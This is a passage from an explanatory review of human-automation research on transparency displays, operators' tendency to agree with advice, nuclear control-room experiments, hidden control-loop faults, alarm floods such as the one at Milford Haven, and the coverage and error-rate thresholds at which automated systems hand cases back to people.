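In many of these experiments, a system recommends an action and the operator accepts or rejects it. Accepting correct advice is a hit, and rejecting it is disuse. Rejecting wrong advice is a correct rejection, and accepting it is misuse.

Overall accuracy does not separate these errors. If a system is right 75% of the time, an operator who accepts everything scores 75% without exercising any judgement. Researchers therefore use two measures from signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise. If $H$ is the share of correct advice that an operator accepts and $F$ is the share of wrong advice they accept, then

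$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the operator tells correct advice from wrong advice, and is zero if they accept both equally often. The bias measure, $c$, is negative when the operator leans towards accepting advice.

Suppose one operator accepts 90% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice ($F$ = 30%), while another accepts 95% of correct advice and 44% of wrong advice ($F$ = 44%). Both have a sensitivity of about 1.8, but the first has a bias of about −0.4 and the second about −0.75. If the system is right 75% of the time, both operators make the right decision in about 85% of cases, but the second accepts more of the system's mistakes. The second operator is therefore much worse where following wrong advice is dangerous and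 rejecting good advice only wastes time.

### Students choosing vehicles

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 undergraduates to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, half with a simple display and half with a fuller one. The students compared the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. The importance of these qualities varied between missions, and route conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's scores. An automated adviser called the Recommender proposed one vehicle, and the student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. The Recommender was right 75% of the time.

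The simple display showed how much weight the Recommender gave to each quality. The fuller display added graphs of both vehicles' scores, the conditions the Recommender had used, and the amount it had added or subtracted for each. If it had left out the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, so a student could find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map. Some graphs contained mistakes too small to affect the recommendation, so students could not simply reject the advice whenever they spotted an error.

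With the fuller display, the hit rate rose from about 86% to 91% and sensitivity from 1.81 to 2.15. Students took 10.7 seconds to make a correct decision instead of 11.7, and rated their workload slightly lower, at 4.2 instead of 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. But the rate of correct rejections hardly changed, from 72% to 73%. The Recommender gave wrong advice 25 times in each block of 100 missions, and students failed to reject about seven of those recommendations with either display. The fuller display reduced disuse but not misuse, and it made students more inclined to agree. Sensitivity can therefore rise without operators catching more of a system's mistakes.

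The students were also better at the task than the Recommender. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found that the students chose correctly about 83% of the time in 20 practice missions without it. When they used the Recommender, the hit and rejection rates imply that they were right on roughly 83% of missions with the simple display and 87% with the fuller one. So only the fuller display appears to have made students with the Recommender more accurate than students alone. Its advice saved them two to four seconds per decision, but they did not rate their workload lower than in practice (4.2). Practice always came first, so experience and fatigue could each have affected this comparison.

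Sixty-seven of the students also saw a label giving the Recommender's confidence in its advice, either "highly confident" (90% sure) or "somewhat confident" (60%). The label mainly changed how willing students were to agree, rather than helping them decide when to check the graphs more carefully. They accepted more of the correct advice when it was labelled "highly confident" than when it was labelled "somewhat confident" (91% against 87%), but rejected less of the wrong advice (64% against 74%). They were about equally good at telling correct advice from wrong under both labels, and students who saw the labels did no better overall than those who did not. The fuller display did not change this pattern. Pilots had benefited from confidence information in an earlier experiment on aircraft icing, but low-confidence advice there was usually wrong, so rejecting it was a good rule.

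### Information without advice, and explanations on request

If explanations encourage agreement, a designer might keep the information and drop the recommendation. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 142 students and a similar vehicle task. One group received no extra information. A second saw the system's final scores for each vehicle, and a third also saw how the system had calculated them. Every student completed 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without.

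Students chose the right vehicle more often with recommendations (89%) than without them (85%). Among students with recommendations, those given extra information did better than those given none, choosing correctly 91% of the time. Extra information made no reliable difference without recommendations, but its benefit did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so explanations may also help people who receive no advice. Still, the results do not support the idea that people use information better when nobody tells them what to choose. Students without recommendations did seem to examine the information slightly more closely, as they correctly judged its accuracy 94% of the time, compared with 93% for students with recommendations.

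Partial explanations were the most demanding. On the NASA-TLX, average workload was 51 with no extra information, 59 with final scores alone and 53 with the calculations as well. Decision times followed the same order, at 14.2, 19.9 and 15.7 seconds. Gegoff and colleagues credit the simple symbols that showed the calculations. Students who saw only a final score probably also had to redo the sum to check it. Showing only the result may therefore leave the operator with most of the work of verifying it.

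Students who received extra information decided more slowly, which seems to conflict with the faster decisions that Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found. The procedure may explain part of the difference. Only the students with extra information had to say, after each choice, whether that information was accurate, which gave them a reason to check it.

Another way to limit reading is to let operators ask for an explanation when they want one. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this in two experiments with the vehicle task. Participants chose the fuller display on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when they found the mission difficult, but not when the decision carried greater risk. They were no more accurate with the choice than with either display all the time.

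In these two experiments, a permanently fuller display sped up decisions but did not make them more accurate either. However, when Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their laboratory's work on the vehicle task, they found that the fuller display improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust. The pooled result is stronger evidence than any one experiment, though it comes from one laboratory and one kind of task. Participants in the 2024 experiment and in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment also learned after every mission whether they had been right, which real operators often don't.

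### Aviators with four tasks at once

People doing the vehicle task usually have only one thing to do. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues gave four tasks at once to 24 US Army aviators, who had flown about 2,600 hours on average. The aviators had to respond to warning lights, tune radios when they heard their callsign, keep a moving circle on a target, and balance fuel between tanks.

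An automated system could take over any of these tasks. It estimated the aviator's workload from a computer model of the tasks in progress. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the system selected a task to automate, and when it fell below a lower limit, the system selected one to give back to the aviator. With voluntary handover, the system suggested the change and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handover, the system made the change itself. The transparent display had a panel showing the estimated workload and the two limits. It also gave the aviator some control over how the system made its decisions. The opaque display had only the switches that showed which tasks were automated. Each aviator worked for ten minutes with each combination of display and handover.

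Vogl and colleagues concluded that the transparent display increased workload (p = .002, η² = .35). The η² value, which measures how much of the variation the display accounts for, is large by the usual standards. They recommend using opaque displays with voluntary handover during demanding phases of flight, and giving explanations mainly in training or on request.

Their figures do not clearly support the claim about workload. "Workload" here was a statistical composite of ten measures, including ratings, heart and pupil measurements, and task scores. Such a composite can differ between displays without showing which was harder to use, so that has to be judged from the individual measures. The aviators' ratings did not differ reliably between displays, either on the NASA-TLX or on a scale they completed every 30 seconds. The table gives the averages for some of the main measures.

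| Average score | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated workload (NASA-TLX, 0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Response to warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

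Only two of the ten workload measures, multitasking efficiency and the response to warning lights, differed reliably between the displays. The report describes both as worse with the transparent display, but the averages suggest the opposite. Vogl and colleagues had reversed the sign of the performance scores so that a higher value would always mean more workload, but they restored the original sign in the table, where higher scores mean better performance. They seem to have lost track of this reversal when they interpreted the results. Unless their note on scoring is wrong, the aviators multitasked slightly better with the transparent display.

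The report has a similar problem with situation awareness, which the researchers measured by freezing the simulation and asking questions. The report says the opaque display led to better projection (anticipating what comes next), but the averages are much higher for the transparent one.

The comprehension results are consistent with the averages. With the transparent display, aviators understood less of what had been happening, especially when the system forced the handover. Voluntary handover improved comprehension with either display. However, one of the comprehension questions asked which tasks the system had automated in the previous round, and people may remember that more easily if they pressed the switch themselves. Some of the benefit of voluntary handover could therefore come from aviators remembering their own actions rather than understanding the situation better.

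With voluntary handover, scores on the radio task were also much higher, and the aviators spent less time watching tasks they had already handed over, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as better-founded trust. Voluntary handover did not reliably reduce the workload composite, and scores on questions about the immediate state of the displays were lower. Even so, the case for letting operators confirm a handover is stronger than the case for hiding the system's reasons.

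### What the reviews found

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir found that the effect of transparency depended partly on the operator's role. In six of their 17 experiments, people responded to a system's proposals. Fuller displays generally helped them judge the proposals without adding workload, although the effect on response time was mixed. In five experiments, people supervised a system and could intervene, and the results also leaned towards better performance. In the other six, people only monitored the system, and the results were unclear, partly because there was little performance to measure.

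Workload rose in only two of the 17 experiments. In one, participants' eyes rested longer on the display as it showed more information. In the other, NASA-TLX scores rose, mainly on the physical demand scale, and the experimenters suspected that participants had counted the extra reading as physical effort. Workload stayed the same or fell in the other experiments that reported it. Situation awareness improved in some of the nine experiments that measured it and showed no effect in the others.

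These results are encouraging but limited. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not pool the experiments statistically because some reported too few figures. Only five experiments measured situation awareness, workload and performance together, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176 people. The review also excluded technical reports, such as the Army study. If researchers publish favourable results in journals more readily than unfavourable ones, a review of journal and conference papers will overstate the benefits of these displays.

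A meta-analysis combines numerical results from many experiments into one estimate. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, which found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, and also improved situation awareness. People also depended more on the automation when it was transparent, which is useful when the automation is right but could increase misuse when it is wrong.

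Rajabiyazdi's analysis, by contrast, did not establish that transparency improves performance. The findings may disagree because the experiments differ so much in their tasks, displays and measures. An average across them may not apply to any display that a designer could build.

### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is time-sharing. An operator with one task has time to read an explanation, but an operator with four must take attention from another task to do so. The panel in the Army study was visual, like most of the operator's other work, so reading it would compete with that work for the same resource under the multiple resource theory that Wang and Pinto describe. This is an inference, because the experiment did not vary the number of tasks.

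Two experiments also count against time-sharing as a full explanation. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite a 2023 experiment that added a second, unautomated task to the vehicle task. The fuller display still improved accuracy and did not increase workload. A 2024 experiment on time pressure gave similar results. One extra task is less demanding than three, however, so these experiments do not rule out that the fuller display reduces accuracy or increases workload when the operator is very busy.

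The relevance of the information to the operator's decision may matter more. The Recommender's graphs showed the sums behind its advice, which a student needed to decide whether to accept it. The Army panel showed why the system would take or return a task. That could help an aviator decide whether to agree to a handover, but not how to tune a radio or balance the fuel. When handovers were forced, the aviator had no decision that the panel could help with.

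The comprehension scores fit this account. The transparent display lowered comprehension by 0.13 with forced handover but by only 0.03 with voluntary handover, and the statistical test confirmed that the display's effect depended on the type of handover. The review also found clearer benefits for people who responded to proposals, which fits the account too. The account is still an inference, because none of these experiments compared relevant and irrelevant explanations in otherwise identical displays.

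Display design could also explain some of the conflict. An operator can take in a symbol beside the relevant score more easily than a paragraph or a separate panel. The reading load in one of the review's experiments and the quick decisions with the calculation symbols both suggest this. In a simulated nuclear plant, separate displays about plant-wide automation brought no clear benefit, and van de Merwe and colleagues thought the displays might have drawn attention away from the process. But the displays that had worked better also described a different kind of automation, so whether the display was separate was not the only difference.

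Differences between students and professionals are a less convincing explanation. Twelve of the review's 17 experiments used people without expertise in the task, so the evidence applies more to beginners than to working operators. But experiments with experts have generally favoured transparency too, according to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft. They cite a 2024 study of 34 ship navigators by van de Merwe and colleagues, though they also take from it a warning about using transparency when decisions are urgent. The Army aviators were experienced pilots but new to these tasks, so their expertise may not have helped them much with the panel.

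The tendency to agree with advice explains a different part of the conflict, which is how a display can improve accuracy without helping operators catch mistakes. In the vehicle experiments, both Gegoff and colleagues and Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found that fuller displays increased this tendency. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency lowered both correct rejections and sensitivity.

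*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports a similar problem. Participants had to detect hostile intentions with an aid that was right 87% of the time. An explanation raised their trust in the aid from 5.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, but it did not change how often they followed the aid when it was wrong, which averaged 71%. They may have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality without using it to check the advice, but the experiment did not establish why their trust rose.

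The bias towards agreement matters most for systems with low universality. Such a system is usually right on common cases, so a display that makes operators more willing to accept its advice will improve overall accuracy. But it may not help in the uncommon cases where the system is wrong and the operator's judgement is most valuable.

Knowing how reliable the system is may change this. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a 2023 experiment with the vehicle task, participants learned before each block of missions how reliable the advice would be. The fuller display helped them reject more of the system's mistakes only when they expected less reliable advice. This is probably because they examined the explanation closely only when they expected to find something wrong, though the researchers did not observe this directly.

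## Hidden control actions and alarm floods in industrial plants

In most of the laboratory experiments, the operator knew that the system had made a decision. But automation in a refinery or power station continuously adjusts valves, pumps and heaters without notifying operators. They mainly see the results, such as a level or temperature that stays where it should. They can lose track of what the automation is doing because it works well, and a fault can then worsen while the readings still look normal.

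### How a control loop hides a fault

A control loop consists of a sensor, a controller and something the controller can adjust, such as a valve. The controller compares the sensor's reading with a target, called the set point, and moves the valve to reduce the difference. If $e(t)$ is that difference at time $t$ and $u_0$ is the valve's starting position, a very common type of controller sets the valve opening as

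$$u(t) = u_0 + K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau,$$

where $K_p$ and $K_i$ are constants that engineers choose. The $K_p$ term responds to the present error. The $K_i$ term adds up past errors, so it keeps moving the valve until the error is gone. This is useful because nobody has to tell the controller when demand on the plant changes. But the controller treats a leak just like a rise in demand, and brings the level back to the set point in both cases.

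Suppose a vessel holds 10 tonnes when full and feeds another unit at 60 tonnes an hour. Its inlet valve passes 60 tonnes an hour when 60% open and 100 when fully open. The controller holds the level at 50%, and an alarm sounds if the level falls to 40%. A leak then starts and grows steadily, reaching 5 tonnes an hour after one hour and 10 after two.

| Time since the leak began | Leak (tonnes per hour) | Inlet valve | Level | Alarm |
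|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% open | 50% | None |
| 4 h | 20 | 80% open | 50% | None |
| 8 h | 40 | Fully open | 50% | None |
| 8 h 38 min | 43 | Fully open | 40% | Low level |
| 9 h 25 min | 47 | Fully open | Empty | Low level |

For eight hours the level shows almost no sign of the leak. Once the valve is fully open, the controller cannot compensate any further, and the vessel loses $2.5s^2$ tonnes in the next $s$ hours. The alarm sounds 38 minutes after the valve reaches its limit, leaving the operator 47 minutes to deal with a large leak before the vessel is empty. Bainbridge warned about this kind of concealment. An operator who had learned of the leak after four hours would still have had a fifth of the valve's capacity in reserve.

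A failing valve can produce the same sequence. If deposits gradually narrow it, the controller opens it wider to get the same flow, and the level stays at the set point until the valve is fully open.

Like a surprised pilot, the operator then has to work out what the automation has been doing, while the plant moves further from normal.

In this example, the valve opening indicated the leak long before the level did. But valves also open and close for ordinary reasons, so a reading of 80% would not necessarily concern an operator. A more useful display would compare the flow into the vessel with the flow out of it. With accurate meters, a warning set at a difference of 5 tonnes an hour would reveal the leak after one hour instead of almost nine.

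### Showing component automation to nuclear crews

In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested whether making such hidden activity visible helps plant operators. They ran three experiments with licensed nuclear operating crews in full-scope simulators, which simulate a whole plant.

The first two experiments dealt with automation of individual components. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) explains the types of component automation. An interlock blocks an action that would be dangerous in the current situation. A controller regulates a quantity such as temperature or pressure. Limitations keep operating values within set bounds, and protections do the same for values that are critical to safety. An automatic program switches a group of components on or off in a fixed order.

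The crews operated the plant themselves and responded when something went wrong. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe the transparent displays, which showed automatic activity next to the component involved. Operators could also follow controllers and programs in detail on separate displays, and they received spoken and visual information about what the automation was doing.

With this information, operators responded faster to minor and major upsets, detected more process deviations, and achieved more of their goals, such as completing all the steps of a start-up. They also rated their tasks as less complex, and the researchers used these ratings to measure workload. These are strong results because performance improved along with the ratings, and the participants were professionals doing something close to their normal work.

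The results for situation awareness were mixed. In the first experiment, operators learned which equipment had failed but not why, and their ratings of their own awareness did not change. In the second, ratings were higher when spoken messages gave both the failure and its cause than when messages described only the behaviour or there were no spoken messages. This suggests that giving the reason for an automatic action matters more than reporting that it happened. However, van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that this rating scale may measure people's confidence in their awareness rather than awareness itself.

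### When automation ran the whole start-up

In the third experiment, automation carried out whole procedures. The crew monitored it as it started the plant from cold and intervened when a failure interrupted it. Without the transparent displays, operators had to infer the state of the plant from process readings such as temperature and pressure. The transparent version kept those readings and added two displays that showed the current step, the actions still to come, any alerts, and what the automation had already done.

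The extra displays did not improve goal achievement, rated performance, workload or situation awareness. Operators who had them detected fewer process deviations and checked system information less often. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that designers should be cautious about extending the principle from component automation to automation that acts as an independent agent.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that, besides being distracted by the separate displays, operators may not have had the capacity to watch both the process and the automation. Separate displays alone cannot explain the result, because operators in the component experiments also had some dedicated displays. A more specific possible explanation is that the new displays showed the automation's progress through the procedure, while the operators' job was to notice when the plant itself was malfunctioning. In the component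 experiments, information about a valve's automatic activity appeared beside the valve and was directly relevant to controlling it.

Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 presentation describes a 2009 study that appears to be the same experiment, and it gives further reasons for caution. The automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power, and the operators were unfamiliar with automation that controlled the whole plant. The researchers also varied staffing across several reactor units, overview displays and scenario complexity, which would have made a benefit of transparency harder to detect. They also looked for signs that operators had lost track of the process, but did not find the decline in performance they had expected. If most operators were following the process anyway, better displays had less room to improve performance.

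The experiment shows that these displays did not help these crews, and that extra information can have drawbacks even when operators do not report a higher workload. It does not show that explaining procedure automation is useless.

### Automation that runs unseen

An alternative is to make some automation so dependable that operators never need to think about it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) discuss this option in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for Idaho National Laboratory. They point out that "transparency" has two opposite meanings. Human factors researchers usually mean that people can see into the automation. In fields such as remote control of robots, it means that people can see through the technology, so that they don't notice it and seem to act on the world directly.

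Their example of successful unseen automation is electronic stability control, which corrects a car's loss of grip during braking and steering. A driver in a skid would gain little from an explanation of how the system is braking each wheel. The equivalent for a nuclear plant would be fail-safe automation that runs in the background and leaves operators free to attend to other things.

Skraaning and colleagues use the 737 MAX as their example of the same approach going badly wrong. Boeing had treated MCAS as a function that would never need human intervention. The researchers speculate that MCAS might have been safe if it had relied on several sensors and if maintenance and cockpit design had been better, and they do not take the accidents as proof that automation should never run unseen.

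They also argue that showing operators everything would almost certainly overload them, and cite the 2009 experiment as evidence that transparency can overload and distract. The evidence for distraction is stronger, since operators in the third experiment detected fewer deviations but did not rate their workload higher. Ratings can miss a real increase in demand, but no other result establishes one.

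It is hard to decide what counts as fail-safe. The level controller in the leaking vessel works as its designers intended for eight hours and would probably pass any reliability test, but it is a hazard because it can run out of capacity without warning. Automation that runs unseen therefore needs some way to become visible before it reaches its limit. Stability control partly meets this need, since US rules require a dashboard lamp that lights when the system develops a fault.

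Skraaning and colleagues do not recommend unseen automation for control rooms, and they ask whether a regulator would accept technology that the crew does not understand. They found no guidance on when to choose unseen automation over a transparent design, or the reverse. They also judge the evidence for transparent designs too weak to guide designers, and want every solution tested with people in realistic conditions.

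### How one fault becomes hundreds of alarms

Plants usually use alarms to make hidden problems visible. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. In practice, engineers can attach an alarm to almost any measurement in a computerised control system, and a single fault may affect many of them.

Suppose a feed pump stops, which triggers one alarm. Flow or pressure then falls at eight points downstream, each with a "low" and a "very low" alarm, which adds 16. Three units shut down for lack of feed, and each produces 20 alarms as its equipment stops, adding 60. Two other readings hover around their alarm thresholds, and each triggers an alarm every ten seconds for ten minutes, adding 120. The operator receives 197 alarms, of which only the first identifies the cause. All of them may be accurate, but together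 they make it harder for the operator to understand the state of the plant.

IChemE defines an alarm flood as a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. These definitions draw on two widely used documents. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of Publication 191, a guide first published in 1999 by an association of engineering equipment users. ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) is the current edition of the American standard ISA-18.2.

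Emerson, a manufacturer of control systems, combines figures from these documents and the international standard IEC 62682. The table gives some of Emerson's targets and the levels at which a plant should take action.

| Measure | Target | Action level |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Average alarms per operator in ten minutes | 1–2 | Over 3 |
| Share of ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
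| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5% | Over 15% |
| Share of alarms from the ten most frequent sources | About 5% or less | Over 20% |
| Alarms active for more than 24 hours | Under 5 on any day | Over 5 |

Another manufacturer, ABB, summarises EEMUA's benchmarks as less than one alarm per ten minutes during steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The steady rate is stricter than the target in Emerson's table, which is closer to what EEMUA calls "manageable".

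Floods need separate limits because an average can hide them. A week has 1,008 ten-minute periods. If one alarm sounds in each of 1,007 periods and 500 sound in the other, the average is about 1.5 per period, which meets Emerson's target. The operator would have an easy week except during the flood, when the alarm system would be useless and was probably needed most.

The evidence for the exact limits is harder to judge. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management* mentions a study in which operators were overloaded if they had to make more than 14 control adjustments and answer 20 or more alarms an hour. That is close to Emerson's action level of 18, but the page does not identify the study. The limits are also based only on the number of alarms, not on how hard each one is to handle. Ten alarms that all point to a stopped pump may be easier to handle than two that seem to contradict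 each other.

Many plants have had trouble meeting the alarm-rate targets even without an upset. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reports alarm rates during normal operation at 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals. About a third met EEMUA's target of less than one alarm in ten minutes, about a quarter had one or two, and the remaining 40% or so had more. The figures date from when the guidance was new, so they don't show how plants perform today.

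### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. An electrical storm had disturbed the plant that morning, and operators spent about five hours trying to stabilise it. During that time they pumped liquid hydrocarbons into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. The vessel overflowed into pipework that led to the flare, which burned off waste gas. A pipe in this system broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

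*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, reports that the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. It also reports that the control-room graphics did not give operators the overview of the process they needed, and that too many alarms made their response less effective.

According to the regulator's full investigation report, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had divided the alarms equally, each would have had about 125 in ten minutes, more than 12 times the rate that now defines an alarm flood.

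The number of alarms only partly explains the explosion. The regulator also criticised poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The alarm flood in the last minutes came hours after the upset began, so a quieter alarm system would have helped most if it had led the operators to the shut valve much earlier.

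The false valve reading and the alarm flood probably made each other worse. An operator who believes a valve is open must look elsewhere for the reason a vessel is filling, and there are many false leads among hundreds of alarms. The regulator recommended that overview displays include, where appropriate, summaries of the mass or volume entering and leaving parts of the process. Such a display could have shown liquid entering the vessel and none leaving, whatever the valve indicator showed. The same comparison would have revealed the leak in the earlier example.

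### Prioritising, grouping and suppressing alarms

The simplest remedy is to remove alarms that require no action and rank the rest by urgency. EEMUA recommends making 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. If the 275 alarms at Milford Haven had followed this split, the two operators would have had about 14 high-priority alarms between them. They could plausibly have read all of those, although the split describes an alarm system as a whole and may not hold during a particular upset. Ranking also depends on how well engineers judge which alarms matter. A low-priority alarm on a minor component may be the first sign of an unusual fault.

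Grouping replaces several related alarms with one. In the pump example, a single "unit 2 shut down" message could replace 20 alarms from that unit. But if the group alarm is already active, a second, unrelated fault in the same unit may produce no new signal. A good design would sound the alarm again when another alarm in the group changes state, and let the operator open the group to see the individual alarms.

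Other techniques reduce repeated alarms. A deadband keeps an alarm active until the reading has moved a set distance back from the threshold, and a debounce timer holds off an alarm until the condition has lasted for a set time. Either could eliminate most of the 120 repeated alarms in the example. A long timer also delays warnings of real problems, so it suits a slowly changing tank level better than a pressure that can rise within seconds.

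Suppression goes further by silencing alarms altogether. An operator can do this by hand for a limited period, which is called shelving, or the system can do it automatically under certain conditions. For example, it might silence all the low-flow alarms downstream of a stopped pump, because low flow is expected there.

That rule becomes dangerous when conditions change. Suppose the pump restarts but the downstream line is now blocked. Low flow is no longer a harmless result of the stopped pump, and the operator needs the alarm. If the alarm is still suppressed, perhaps because the system has not registered the restart, the operator will hear nothing and may assume that the flow is normal. Instrumentation Tools therefore recommends controls that reactivate suppressed alarms when they become relevant. Shelving can expire automatically, and a permanent list of silenced alarms lets the next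 shift see which ones are off.

Automatic alarm suppression is an automated decision system because it selects which alarms operators see. Engineers base its rules on upsets they anticipate, so it is likely to be less reliable in unfamiliar failures than in familiar ones. It may therefore lack universality in the cases where operators most depend on alarms.

According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), meeting EEMUA's recommendations may mean cutting the number of alarms by a factor of ten, and organisations struggle to do this while maintaining operators' situation awareness. A plant could meet every numerical target by deleting alarms that operators use to follow the process. Information that someone needs but does not have to act on should therefore move to a trend or overview display.

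### Automated procedures and AI aids

Control-room researchers have recently returned to procedure automation, where the third nuclear experiment found no benefit from transparency. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure* (2025) tested how the level of automation affects workload and trust when people follow an emergency procedure in a simulated nuclear plant. The experiment combined the NASA-TLX and other questionnaires with a secondary task and physiological measures, which is a better basis for judging workload than ratings alone.

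Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a framework for designing steam generator automation in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*. They write that the industry has already replaced traditional instruments with digital ones and now faces a move towards intelligent systems. Both projects address how people and automation should share the work, not how much of the automation people should see.

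An AI-based aid could help in an alarm flood by proposing a likely cause instead of listing every symptom. Idaho National Laboratory has developed several versions of a computerised support system that rapidly assesses the plant and recommends responses but leaves the actions to operators. Skraaning and colleagues expect future aids to include learning systems that even their designers may not fully understand. For these, they suggest giving operators a simplified rationale for each recommendation, as a middle course between full explanation and none. They present this as an idea for development and had found no established design method for it.

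A simplified rationale could be risky during an upset. Fuller displays made students in the vehicle experiments more inclined to accept advice, even with 25 seconds to consider it. An operator facing an alarm every few seconds would have far less time to check. If an aid attributed the alarms to a stopped pump when the cause was a shut valve, a plausible explanation could keep the operator looking in the wrong place. Showing the flow readings that support the diagnosis, and any that conflict with it, would let the operator check it.

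## How the limits of a system's coverage are set and measured

Every automated decision system has a competence boundary. For example, an alarm aid has crossed its boundary when it attributes an alarm to a stopped pump but the cause is a shut valve. How much the boundary matters to the operator depends largely on what the system does with the cases beyond it.

### What a system can do with a case beyond its competence

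When a case falls outside its coverage, a system can hand the case back to a person, decide it badly without warning, or force it into a category that does not fit.

When an automated system hands a case back, it adds to the operator's workload because someone has to decide the case, but the system adds no error of its own. Waymo's driverless cars handed decisions back at unlit traffic signals in San Francisco when they sent staff requests to confirm a choice.

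A system that decides badly without warning saves the operator work but produces errors. Its wrong decisions look like its right ones, so the operator has no particular reason to check them. Fortune reported in November 2026 that several Waymo cars had entered a construction closure in California, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The cars had apparently treated the closed road as open. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted.

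Forcing a case into a category that does not fit also produces an error, but better training would not prevent this one. For example, a program that must label every fault report "electrical" or "mechanical" will mislabel a report of a software fault. To avoid the error, the program needs another category or a way to return the report. Some benefit and tax systems make errors of this kind.

Handing a case back to the operator also works only if the operator notices. When the A330's stall warning stopped, the crew got no indication that they now had to judge for themselves whether the aircraft was stalled.

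### Coverage and the error rate among accepted cases

Coverage, the share of cases that a system decides itself, means little without the error rate among those accepted cases. Suppose there are $n$ cases. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the system decides case $i$ and 0 if it returns it, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the system's decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum a_i}{n}, \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{\sum a_i e_i}{\sum a_i}.$$

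Competent coverage is coverage × (1 − error rate).

If a system accepts 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 1% of them wrong, it makes 8 errors. Its coverage is 80%, and its competent coverage (the share of all cases it accepts and gets right) is 79.2%. Now suppose a manager removes the option of returning cases, and the system gets 20% of the other 200 wrong. Competent coverage rises to 95.2%, but errors rise from 8 to 48.

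Whether the change is worthwhile depends partly on how well staff would decide those 200 cases. If they got 5% wrong, returning the cases to them would reduce total errors from 48 to 18. If they got 20% wrong, the total would stay at 48.

Many systems decide which cases to return using a confidence score, an estimate of the probability that a decision is right. The system accepts a case if its score reaches a threshold. The table extends the example to four thresholds.

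| Lowest confidence accepted | Cases accepted | Cases returned | Errors | Error rate among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 800 | 200 | 8 | 1.0% |
| 80% | 900 | 100 | 20 | 2.2% |
| No threshold | 1,000 | 0 | 48 | 4.8% |

A graph of the error rate against coverage is called a risk–coverage curve. It slopes upwards here because the errors are concentrated among the low-confidence cases. If the score were unrelated to whether a decision was correct, the error rate would be about 4.8% at every threshold, and returning cases would not make the remaining decisions more reliable.

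The overall error rate also understates how often the system errs on the cases added by removing a threshold. Removing the 80% threshold raises the overall rate by only 2.6 percentage points, but the system gets 28 of the 100 added cases wrong. That 28% is the figure to compare with a person's error rate on the same cases.

The best threshold depends on costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the system is wrong about a case, $h$ the chance that a person would be wrong, $r$ the cost of returning the case and $c$ the cost of an error. Returning it is cheaper when $r + hc < pc$, or

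$$p > \frac{r}{c} + h.$$

If returning a case to a person takes ten minutes of work, correcting an error takes two hours, and people are wrong 5% of the time, the system should return any case where its own chance of error is above about 13%. Where an error could kill someone, the work of returning a case is tiny compared with the harm of an error ($r/c$ is close to zero), so the system should return almost any case that a person would decide better.

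### What an average hides

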